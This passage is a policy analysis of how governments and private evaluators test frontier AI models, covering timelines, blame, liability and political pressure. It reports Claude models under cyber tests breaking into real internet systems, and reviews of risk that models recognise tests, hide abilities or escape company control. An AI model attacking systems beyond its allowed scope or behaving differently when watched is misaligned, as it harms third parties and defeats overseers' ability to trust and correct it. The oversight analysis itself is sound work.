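The results of a dangerous-capability test can themselves be dangerous, since a report on biological weapons might reveal which model helps most and how to get around its refusals. Contractors may also see the provider's source code or model weights. Each additional organisation with access increases the risk that the results, code or weights will leak, and FAR.AI's group includes six organisations.

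Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has suitable information security or can use someone else's. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect a provider's secrets, but dismissal doesn't undo a leak. It would be safer to have contractors do the most sensitive work on computers that the Commission or the provider controls.

Technopolis's project runs until the end of 2028, and FAR.AI's is also due to last three years. When the contracts end, the Commission will keep its private tests, but the people who know why they chose each question and which odd results to ignore may move on to other clients. The Commission will also need to replace the tests regularly as models improve.

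The Office could prepare by having its own staff run some tests alongside the contractors and by requiring the contractors to hand over their code, failed attempts and expert comparisons. If contractors ran every test for three years, nobody at the Office would have used the software they left behind.

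## How well and how fast have governments tested models?

Government testers in Britain (AISI) and the United States (CAISI) can measure some of a new model's dangerous abilities within weeks if the company provides the model. Neither agency can force a company to do so. The EU's AI Office can, but it has no publicly known evaluations under Article 92 of the EU AI Act. METR, a private evaluator, has studied how Anthropic uses AI internally, also at the company's invitation.

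### Testing by invitation

OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI models to test since 2024. In spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Google, Microsoft and xAI (the maker of Grok) agreed to do the same, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models never released to the public. Companies often supply a version with fewer safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

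Forty evaluations in about two years is a respectable pace, but the total doesn't show how thorough each one was, and several may have covered the same model. Outsiders can do little to judge their quality because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely models perform. The five companies don't include Meta or any Chinese developer. Any of the five can withdraw at any time, and CAISI can't delay a model's release.

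On 2 June 2026, President Trump added another voluntary channel by signing the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating advanced models before release. The National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and code-breaking, will run classified benchmarks. According to Roll Call (2026), these benchmarks determine which models count as frontier models, and developers can submit those models to the government up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive them. Developers and the agencies can choose these partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

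The government had considered a 90-day window, according to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reports that the agencies had a 60-day deadline, which fell on 1 August.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly rules out a licensing or preclearance system. The analysis on Mondaq nevertheless predicts that participation will become almost mandatory, because a company that stays out risks national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The administration's request that OpenAI restrict access to GPT-5.6, mentioned in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), supports that prediction.

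AISI's access is just as voluntary, and the American government can interrupt it. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico story cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

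The administration then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites a Telegraph report of 11 October. By then the public had been using the models for almost three weeks. If both reports are right, AISI lost its chance to test them before release.

### Testing Claude Mythos

AISI got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had been running the same kinds of cyber test since 2023 and could compare Mythos with earlier models on equal terms.

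AISI also tested Mythos Preview on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden text. It succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

For the network attack, AISI compared nine models and let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) in each attempt. The model was still making progress near that limit, so its three successes in ten attempts are more likely to understate than overstate what an attacker with more computing power could achieve on the same network.

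With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty matters when comparing models, but it hardly matters when deciding whether the model can take over such a network, since one success proves that it can.

AISI soon had to make such a comparison. On 13 May it reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had taken over the network in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck almost one time in five. But the newer version also completed the industrial simulation, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts. Together, the two results make a real improvement likely.

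In April, AISI warned that Mythos Preview's failure on the industrial simulation might not mean much. Anyone who was still reassured could have relied on that result for only 36 days after the model's announcement.

AISI's testing has also gone wrong. AISI had given AI agents internet access to match a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs the agents used that access against real systems. AISI reported the incident in August 2026. It happened while AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, a later model, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

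AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing, so its riskiest cyber tests were still on hold when the new models came out on 22 September. AISI could not have run those tests on the models before release, even without the White House's request.

### Did the companies change anything?

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. This is the best evidence that AISI's work is useful to companies, but the count doesn't show how serious the vulnerabilities were, how many the companies fixed, or whether the companies already knew about them.

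Some findings are easier to act on than others. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards, the company can block it and ask them to try again. If they find that the model is very good at hacking, there may be nothing to repair, and the company has to decide who should get the model and with what restrictions. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, but it is unclear whether AISI's results influenced this decision.

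In its early account of its methods, AISI wrote that the science was too young for outside evaluations to certify a model as safe. It also warned that a light test might miss a danger and so fail to trigger the deeper test that would have found it.

### Which governments saw Mythos?

The British government tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview early, although it has no power to demand access to models. The Next Web reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic. The EU, which has the strongest law, was still demanding access that spring. Anthropic later offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

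The EU's powers would not have helped much at that point. The Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until 2 August. It also wanted Europeans to be able to use Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems, including those of hospitals and banks, before criminals did. Article 92 covers evaluations but not this defensive use.

Access to Mythos therefore depended more on Anthropic's choices, and on White House opposition to sharing the model more widely, than on any government's legal powers. From August the EU could insist on evaluating a model covered by the Act. But a government that first gets access to a model through Article 92 will usually get it after release, whereas AISI can often test models before release.

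### What did METR see at Anthropic?

AISI's cyber tests measured what Mythos could do. METR has also examined whether Anthropic's arguments about the safety of its models are sound. Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The report makes eight linked claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

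Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report for their October review of this part. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason is less reassuring because it weakens as models become more capable.

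The reviewers called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment itself, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and that outsiders therefore could not assess, also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had much more access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

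METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement where other experts might disagree. The October review relied on far less information and had no redactions. METR's greater access gave it better evidence but left outsiders less able to check its reasoning. A regulator could avoid part of this problem if it had a legal right to see the evidence and kept it confidential.

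METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report, though the revision would not change any model.

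Preparing records for METR also led Anthropic to discover an incident it had missed. In July, after searching about 141,000 test transcripts, Anthropic had disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

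METR didn't find the fourth case itself, but Anthropic might not have looked again without an outsider waiting for the records. A government test of the model would probably not have revealed the case, because the evidence was in the company's files. In all four cases, a model was taking a cyber test built by the same outside partner, and a configuration mistake had connected the test to the open internet. Private evaluators, like AISI, have therefore had trouble containing dangerous tests.

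*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it lacks independence and staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR's critical reviews are some evidence that it can think independently, but Gyges is right about its authority. AISI is in the same position, since it also relies on companies to give it access and act on its findings.

### How long does each route take?

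A quick test is of little use if it starts too late or nobody acts on the result. The three main routes differ in when testing starts, how long it takes and what happens afterward.

| Route | Time to start | Time to test | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing before release | None, once the company shares the model | Days to several weeks; the US order allows up to 30 days | Immediate if the company agrees, but nobody can force it |
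| Evaluation under Article 92 | Unknown; the Commission must consult the AI Board and may have to request information first | Unknown | Unclear for an order to change or withdraw a model; at least 21 days for the provider's reply before a fine |
| Yearly private audit | Up to a year after release | Unknown for AI; the Illinois requirement starts in 2028 | In Illinois, 30 days to publish the report; the auditor can't order changes |

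The 30 days under the American order are enough for a standard test but may be too short for an intensive one. AISI's early estimates were one to two weeks for a light test, another one to two weeks for a standard test if the light one raised concerns, and several weeks for the most intensive work. If "several" means at least three, all three in sequence would take at least five weeks. Testers who already suspected a serious danger could start the intensive work on the first day.

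The Commission has never shown how quickly it could start an evaluation, so the only evidence so far on the European route is how long its questions to companies have taken. It sent its first requests on 24 August and was still assessing answers from OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 December, 102 days later. Part of that delay came from a second round of questions, which it sent to the two companies in October.

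When audits are yearly, the delay depends on when the company releases the model. If a model comes out the day after one audit period ends, the next period won't end for another 12 months. For releases spread evenly over the year, the average wait is six months, plus the time the auditor needs to finish the report.

Companies replace their models much faster than that. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 some time after 15 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, less than ten weeks later. The timeline below starts when a company releases a model and assumes that every step moves at the pace of these examples.

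| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −30 | The US government can start testing, if partners receive the model on release day |
| 0 | The company releases the model |
| 36 | AISI reports on a more capable version, as with Mythos Preview |
| 69 at the latest | The company releases the next model in the series, as with Opus 5.5 |
| 97 | An outside reviewer publishes an opinion, as METR did 97 days after the date that Anthropic's August report covered |
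| 102 | The Commission is still assessing answers, if it sent its first questions on release day |
| About 120 to 210 | Models that anyone can download reach a similar level of cyber ability |
| 182 on average, 365 at the latest | The yearly audit period ends |

Britain's AI Security Institute found that the downloadable models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Once criminals can download an equally capable model, withdrawing the closed model does much less good. A withdrawal order issued six months after release may therefore come too late to prevent the harm, even if the company obeys at once.

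Voluntary testing is the only route on this timeline likely to produce a result before release. A yearly audit would be too slow to catch a dangerous model before release, but it could still show whether the company had followed its own rules that year. The delay matters less when checking a company's habits, which may change little from one model to the next.

### Models at work before release

The timeline starts at release, but a model can do damage before then. On 15 July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model was "Model 2", which it used only internally and judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. The company's August report covers this model and describes how Anthropic reviews models before its own staff use them. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models automating AI research had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's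 early-warning threshold.

A tester who gets a model 30 days before release may be examining one that the company's engineers have used for months. The January incident that Anthropic found in August involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A test just before launch comes too late if the danger is that a model attacks outside systems during development or interferes with the company's research.

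METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could start operating outside the companies' control. METR says that, with a few stated exceptions, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot suggests that an outsider can study several companies in the same month, at least when they cooperate.

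The AI Office may have trouble doing the same because the AI Act exempts research and testing before release. An auditor with access to a company's records could review its internal use of models regardless of release dates, but would mostly learn about problems after they happened.

### Are public testers better than private ones?

AISI ran cyber tests on Mythos 5, while METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the model's risks, so their findings can't show which organisation is more competent. AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes for a fairer comparison, but they may not have had the same access or run the same tests.

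In a fair comparison, a public and a private team would get the same model version, access, time and questions. A third party could first hide a few weaknesses in the model, then count how many each team found. It could also hire half of the private teams through the model's developer and half through a public authority, to see whether the client affected how harshly they judged the results. It is unclear whether anyone has run such a comparison.

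Some risks would be hard to use even in a well-designed comparison. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests, so two teams could give a model the same good score and both be wrong. A first comparison should probably use cyberattacks, because both teams could at least agree on whether the model had taken over the network.

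## Who is blamed, and does approval protect the company?

Officials and auditors can measure a model well and still make a poor decision about it, because they also think about what will happen to them if they are wrong. People tend to blame an authority more for letting a harmful product through than for delaying a useful one, a tendency called blame asymmetry. The company, meanwhile, worries about whether passing the check will protect it when someone sues.

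### A useful model that an agency would block

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of causing 100 units of harm to society, so the expected harm from releasing it is 5 units. More testing would remove the danger but delay the release, and hospitals, software firms and other users would lose 8 units of benefit while they waited. Society is better off by 3 units if the company releases the model now.

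Now suppose a public agency has to approve the release. The public will blame it for all of any harm but for only a tenth of the cost of delay, since most people who would have benefited never find out what they missed. The agency compares an expected harm of 5 with a delay cost of 0.8 and blocks the model. With these weights, it would approve a model only if the chance of harm were below 0.8%, although society would gain from any release with a chance below 8%.

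The weights could easily differ for AI. If investigators could trace only one harm in ten to a model, the expected blame for releasing it would fall to 0.5, and the agency would approve it. AI companies also complain about delays more loudly than patients who have never heard of a drug. If the agency also took half the blame for delay, it would approve models with up to a 40% chance of causing harm, which is far too lenient.

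### Is the FDA too cautious?

The best-studied case is American drug approval. In the early 1960s, a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking its maker for more data. After doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects abroad, President Kennedy gave her a medal. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

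In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost to patients. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman concluded that patients lost much more from missing out on new drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

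The sudden fall makes the law a likely cause, but thalidomide would probably have made companies and doctors more careful even without it. Economists who later used Britain as a comparison found that drug research had become less productive there too, though the decline was smaller than in the United States. Counting new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough. Most importantly, Peltzman measured the effect of a stricter law, so his figures can't show whether officials were more cautious than the law required, as blame asymmetry would predict.

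In 1974 the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said that he knew of no case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, and that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Schmidt was defending his agency, but his claim was easy to check.

Political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that the FDA's power depends on its reputation with doctors, companies, patients and Congress. The agency can end a delay at any time, but withdrawing a drug amounts to admitting a mistake, so it has a reason to wait before approving one. Concern for its reputation can also make it hurry. In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter found that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with more news coverage and wealthier patient organisations.

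AIDS activists drew attention to the harm caused by delay in 1988, when they surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and the agency later created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. In 2020 it authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine three weeks after the application. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines that year had unprecedented net benefits. This shows how much harm a delay can do, but also that the FDA can move quickly under intense public attention.

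A 1977 Cato Institute essay describes opposite complaints, that the FDA approves drugs too readily and that it rejects them too readily, and finds no obvious way to decide between them. Both may be right about different drugs. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what risk of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept. The usual limit is 2.5%, but they estimated that it should be about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and below 2% for prostate cancer. A general fear of blame would not explain why the usual limit is too lenient for some diseases.

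### A regulator that need not approve anything

The AI Office faces a different choice, mainly whether to start an evaluation, because providers can release models without its permission. If it does nothing, nobody has to wait, so nobody can blame it for a delay.

Suppose the model in the example is already on sale. If it is dangerous, an evaluation would have a 60% chance of finding the danger, and the provider would then fix it before anyone was hurt. The evaluation would therefore reduce expected harm by 3 (60% of 5). If the evaluation costs 1, society gains 2 from it.

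The Office may see it differently. If it tests the model and misses the danger, it could get all 5 units of blame. If it doesn't test, most of the blame goes to the provider, and the Office might get a fifth, or 1 unit. With a 40% chance that a test misses the danger, the Office's expected blame is 2 if it tests and 1 if it doesn't. It would then rather not test, even before counting the cost of testing.

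Fear of blame can therefore make a licensing agency too strict and a regulator with optional powers too passive. Better testers would help, since the Office would be safer from blame if it tested and found more than 80% of dangers. It would also help if the public held the Office responsible for dangers it had never looked for. In the example, the Office would choose to test if it expected to receive more than 40% of the blame for doing nothing.

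If the AI Office tests a model and finds nothing wrong, the provider could announce this, and many people would take it as approval even though the AI Act offers no certificate. The Office could make the claim less misleading by publishing which risks it tested, for how long and with what access.

It is unclear whether such worries have influenced the Office so far, since its small staff and the fact that its powers are new could explain the lack of evaluations equally well. The summer's incidents and November's open letter also put it under pressure to act. A legal duty to test would prevent the Office from avoiding tests altogether, but a worried Office could still choose an easy one.

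### What a private auditor has to lose

A private auditor usually has more to fear from its client than from the public. Suppose a harsh report creates a 30% chance of losing a contract worth 10, an expected loss of 3. A lenient report costs the auditor money only if the danger is real and someone later traces it back to the audit. Suppose the danger has a 5% chance of being real, and a real danger has a 20% chance of being traced to the audit, which would lose the auditor 100 in damages and future business. The expected loss from leniency is then 1, so the auditor is better off financially writing the lenient report.

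An authority that rechecked audits could change this. In this example, a harsh report would be the cheaper choice once the authority exposed more than 60% of the dangers that auditors missed.

The threat of losing everything does not always make an auditor careful. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for providing it with other services. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after Enron's accounting fraud became public.

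### When approval stops a lawsuit

A liability shield is a rule or practice by which official approval protects a company from later legal claims. Two US Supreme Court decisions show that FDA approval can protect the maker of a medical device but usually doesn't protect the maker of a brand-name drug.

Charles Riegel was seriously injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter burst in a coronary artery. The catheter had premarket approval, the FDA's strictest check for devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that this approval barred state-law claims that the catheter's design or label was unsafe. Federal device law forbids states from adding their own safety "requirements", and the Court counted the legal duties behind such claims as requirements. A patient can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's rules. Devices that took the easier 510(k) route generally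 get no such protection, because the FDA has only compared them with an older product.

Diana Levine, a musician, lost an arm after a clinic injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan and some of it reached an artery. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out this method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court ruled 6–3 that she could sue. Congress had not written a similar ban for prescription drugs, and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.

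The second reason applies well to AI. A provider that learns of a danger can often tighten its safeguards within hours, so a regulator's approval of an earlier version is a poor excuse for leaving them unchanged. Downloadable models are harder to correct, but their providers know this before release.

Protecting approved companies from lawsuits can also make officials more cautious. If victims get nothing because the agency's approval prevents them from suing the company, they have more reason to blame the agency.

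### Europe's new liability law

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 gives official checks much less weight. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal property or data.

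Breaking the rules hurts a company in court more than following them helps. If a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court does not presume that a product was safe because the manufacturer followed every rule. Compliance is a complete defence only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect.

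Courts must also consider a recall or other safety measure by an authority. If the AI Office ordered a provider to fix its safeguards, the order could therefore support a claim by someone the model had already harmed. A clean evaluation might be useful evidence for the provider, but it wouldn't end the case.

The directive leaves large gaps for AI. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company such as Hugging Face would need another legal basis. Someone harmed by a cyberattack would have to link the damage to a defect in a particular model, although courts can ease this burden when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The provider can't escape liability just because a criminal also contributed to the damage. But courts will have to decide whether a model that helps a hacker is defective or is an ordinary tool that someone misused.

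### Who can sue the checker?

Americans can sue their federal government for its employees' negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. In 1973 a fire that began in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris. The airline, Varig, and relatives of the dead argued that the American authorities had certified the aircraft even though its waste bin broke a fire-safety rule. The Supreme Court rejected their claims in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) because it considered the authorities' decision to spot-check manufacturers' work, instead of inspecting everything, a policy choice about how to use limited resources.

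*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited this immunity. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said officials had licensed the vaccine without test data the rules required. The Court let the case go ahead because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule.

An American agency that could choose which AI models to test would therefore probably be immune if it missed a danger. Victims would have a much better case if the agency skipped a specific test that the law required. This gives an agency a reason to prefer vague duties. The Act does not cover independent contractors, so a private laboratory testing for the government could be easier to sue than the government.

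Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to pay for damage its institutions unlawfully cause. The claimant must show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect individuals, and a direct link between the breach and the loss. Where the Commission has wide discretion, as it does over whether to evaluate a model, a breach is serious enough only if the Commission manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion. A victim would struggle to meet this standard if the Commission's AI Office had simply never tested the model.

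Companies also find it difficult to sue under Article 340. Schneider Electric sought about €1.7 billion after the Commission unlawfully blocked its takeover of a competitor in 2001. The EU's highest court ruled in 2009 that the company could recover only some of its costs from taking part in a further review. The prospect of paying damages is therefore unlikely to influence the AI Office as much as political blame does.

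Private auditors have no such immunity, as TÜV found in France after the breast-implant scandal. But American courts are often reluctant to let outsiders sue a financial auditor for careless work. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's highest court generally limited ordinary negligence claims to the auditor's client. Courts may be more willing to hear claims from people who are physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher whose magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval.

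Industry groups have asked for AI auditors to face legal consequences for negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The threat would make auditors more careful, but raising the potential damages beyond an auditor's assets and insurance would have no further effect, because the auditor couldn't pay them. A small nonprofit, for example, couldn't pay for a billion-dollar cyberattack. Strict liability rules might also drive some of the few qualified evaluators out of the market. Lawmakers could require auditors to carry insurance up to a fixed amount, if insurers were willing to sell it.

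### California's offer to certified developers

Lawmakers can encourage companies to accept a voluntary check by offering legal protection in return. California's SB 813 originally took this approach. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

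Supporters wanted experts to write the safety standards because AI changes too quickly for ordinary legislation. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that this would encourage companies to follow the latest practice and give them legal clarity. The offer might also have drawn in smaller developers that no audit law covers. Fathom, the organisation behind the bill, had a direct interest in the result because it hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

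The committee's staff objected that immunity would remove the reason to stay careful after certification. Suppose a developer finds that a fix costing 2 would cut its model's chance of causing a harm of 100 from 5% to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by 4. A developer liable for the harm would make the fix, but one with complete immunity would save nothing by making it. The defence would also have covered businesses that used a certified product. In the committee's example, a company keeps its driverless cars on the road after noticing serious safety problems, and the family of a pedestrian they kill can't sue anyone for negligence.

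The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The only penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation. If lenient certification pleases the client and cancels the victims' claims, almost nobody with money at stake has a reason to insist on strict checks.

In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. Courts would have assumed that a certified developer had taken due care until the victim produced evidence to the contrary. This would have protected developers much less than the defence, but it could still have reduced their incentive to fix problems. If it caused half of all valid claims to fail, the developer in the example would spend 2 on a fix to save 2, and so would have no financial reason to make it.

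The bill did not become law that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom planned to return with a different type of legal protection. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the presumption was no longer among the bill's provisions by January 2026, although the cost estimate still mentioned it.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no liability shield. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Audits are voluntary, and the state must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for designating auditors. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors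 by 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The Consumer Attorneys of California had wanted courts to keep judging whether a company had been careful and to consider any audit as evidence, and the final rule is close to that. Under this rule, a good audit helps a company more than a superficial one, since a victim's lawyer can challenge the audit in court. But companies have only a weak reason to volunteer for an audit. Illinois avoided that problem by requiring audits for the largest developers, so it did not need to offer them immunity as an incentive.

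### Stronger shields in Ohio and Illinois

Ohio's House Bill 628 still includes the kind of protection that California dropped. According to BillTrack50, verification would be voluntary and would create a rebuttable presumption against liability. In *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note*, the Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects this protection to encourage developers to take part.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further and required no outside check. It would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have qualified by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic supported a rival one. Experts told Fortune that SB 3444 was a weak approach and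 unlikely to pass.

| Proposal | What the company does | What it gets | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, first version | Gets a voluntary certificate | A defence against almost all injury and property claims | Replaced in 2025 |
| California SB 813, final version | Has a voluntary audit | A court may consider the audit | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| Ohio HB 628 | Has a voluntary verification | A rebuttable presumption against liability | In a House committee (undated record) |
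| Illinois SB 3444 | Publishes a safety protocol and report | No liability for critical harms unless intentional or reckless | Sent back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's federal framework | Has a government evaluation and yearly private audits | No separate state laws on the same risks | A company proposal, published on 2 June 2026 |

### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year.

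In return, OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same frontier safety risks, which would spare companies from complying with several overlapping sets of rules. It does not ask for immunity from lawsuits, and says liability rules should not contain "blanket safe harbors". The required evaluation would go beyond what CAISI can demand today. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so a developer that ignored a warning would find it hard to blame the government later.

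An agency that feared blame could let the deadline pass, and the model would go on sale without any government finding that might later prove wrong. The drug law before 1962 worked similarly, except that Kelsey could keep the deadline from passing by declaring the application incomplete.

OpenAI's position on liability is also vague. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) calls it a stance rather than a standard and notes that it does not specify how careful a developer must be, who could sue, or whether following the federal rules would protect a developer or merely count as evidence of due care. She also warns that Congress could cancel the state laws years before the federal tests were ready.

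Congress has considered similar bargains. A draft House bill in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years and required private audits twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September combined an override of state laws with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Congress had passed neither bill by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the three leading federal proposals would leave stronger state laws in place.

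If lawmakers again consider overriding state law, the wording of the override could matter more than any promise about safe harbours. The medical device law in *Riegel* banned conflicting state "requirements" without mentioning lawsuits, and the Supreme Court still used it to block one. An AI law with similar wording could give developers protection from lawsuits that nobody had openly proposed. Congress could prevent this by stating in the law that people may still sue for injuries under state law.

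## Which arrangement better resists political pressure and capture?

Politicians and companies can both put pressure on whoever tests an AI model to reach the result they want. Elected leaders may want a test to help an ally, punish a critic or protect a trade deal, while AI companies want to sell their models with few restrictions. A public authority is more exposed to pressure from politicians and a private auditor to pressure from companies, though each faces both.

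### How independent is the AI Office?

The AI Office is part of the Commission's technology department, not an independent agency. Virkkunen is politically responsible for the department, and major decisions such as large fines normally go to all 27 commissioners. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. But they also negotiate trade with the United States and try to attract investment in AI, so they may have to weigh a fine against a trade deal.

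EU law gives national data protection authorities much stronger protection, because it requires them to act with complete independence. A similar EU agency for AI would be harder to create, because the EU's highest court has limited how much discretion the institutions can give agencies since its *Meroni* ruling of 1958. The court has relaxed this limit, so an agency that only tested models and published the results, leaving decisions on fines to the Commission, would probably be lawful.

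American pressure on the EU's digital rules has been open and frequent. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose taxes and fines he considered unfair to American technology companies. In April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission opposing the draft Code of Practice. The Code still came out in July. It was about two months late, but its drafters had many other disputes to settle.

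The best evidence that this pressure affects enforcement comes from competition law. According to Reuters, the Commission planned to fine Google on 1 September 2025 but postponed the fine after the trade commissioner objected. It fined Google €2.95 billion on 5 September. Trade worries evidently delayed the fine, but outsiders can't tell whether they also changed the amount.

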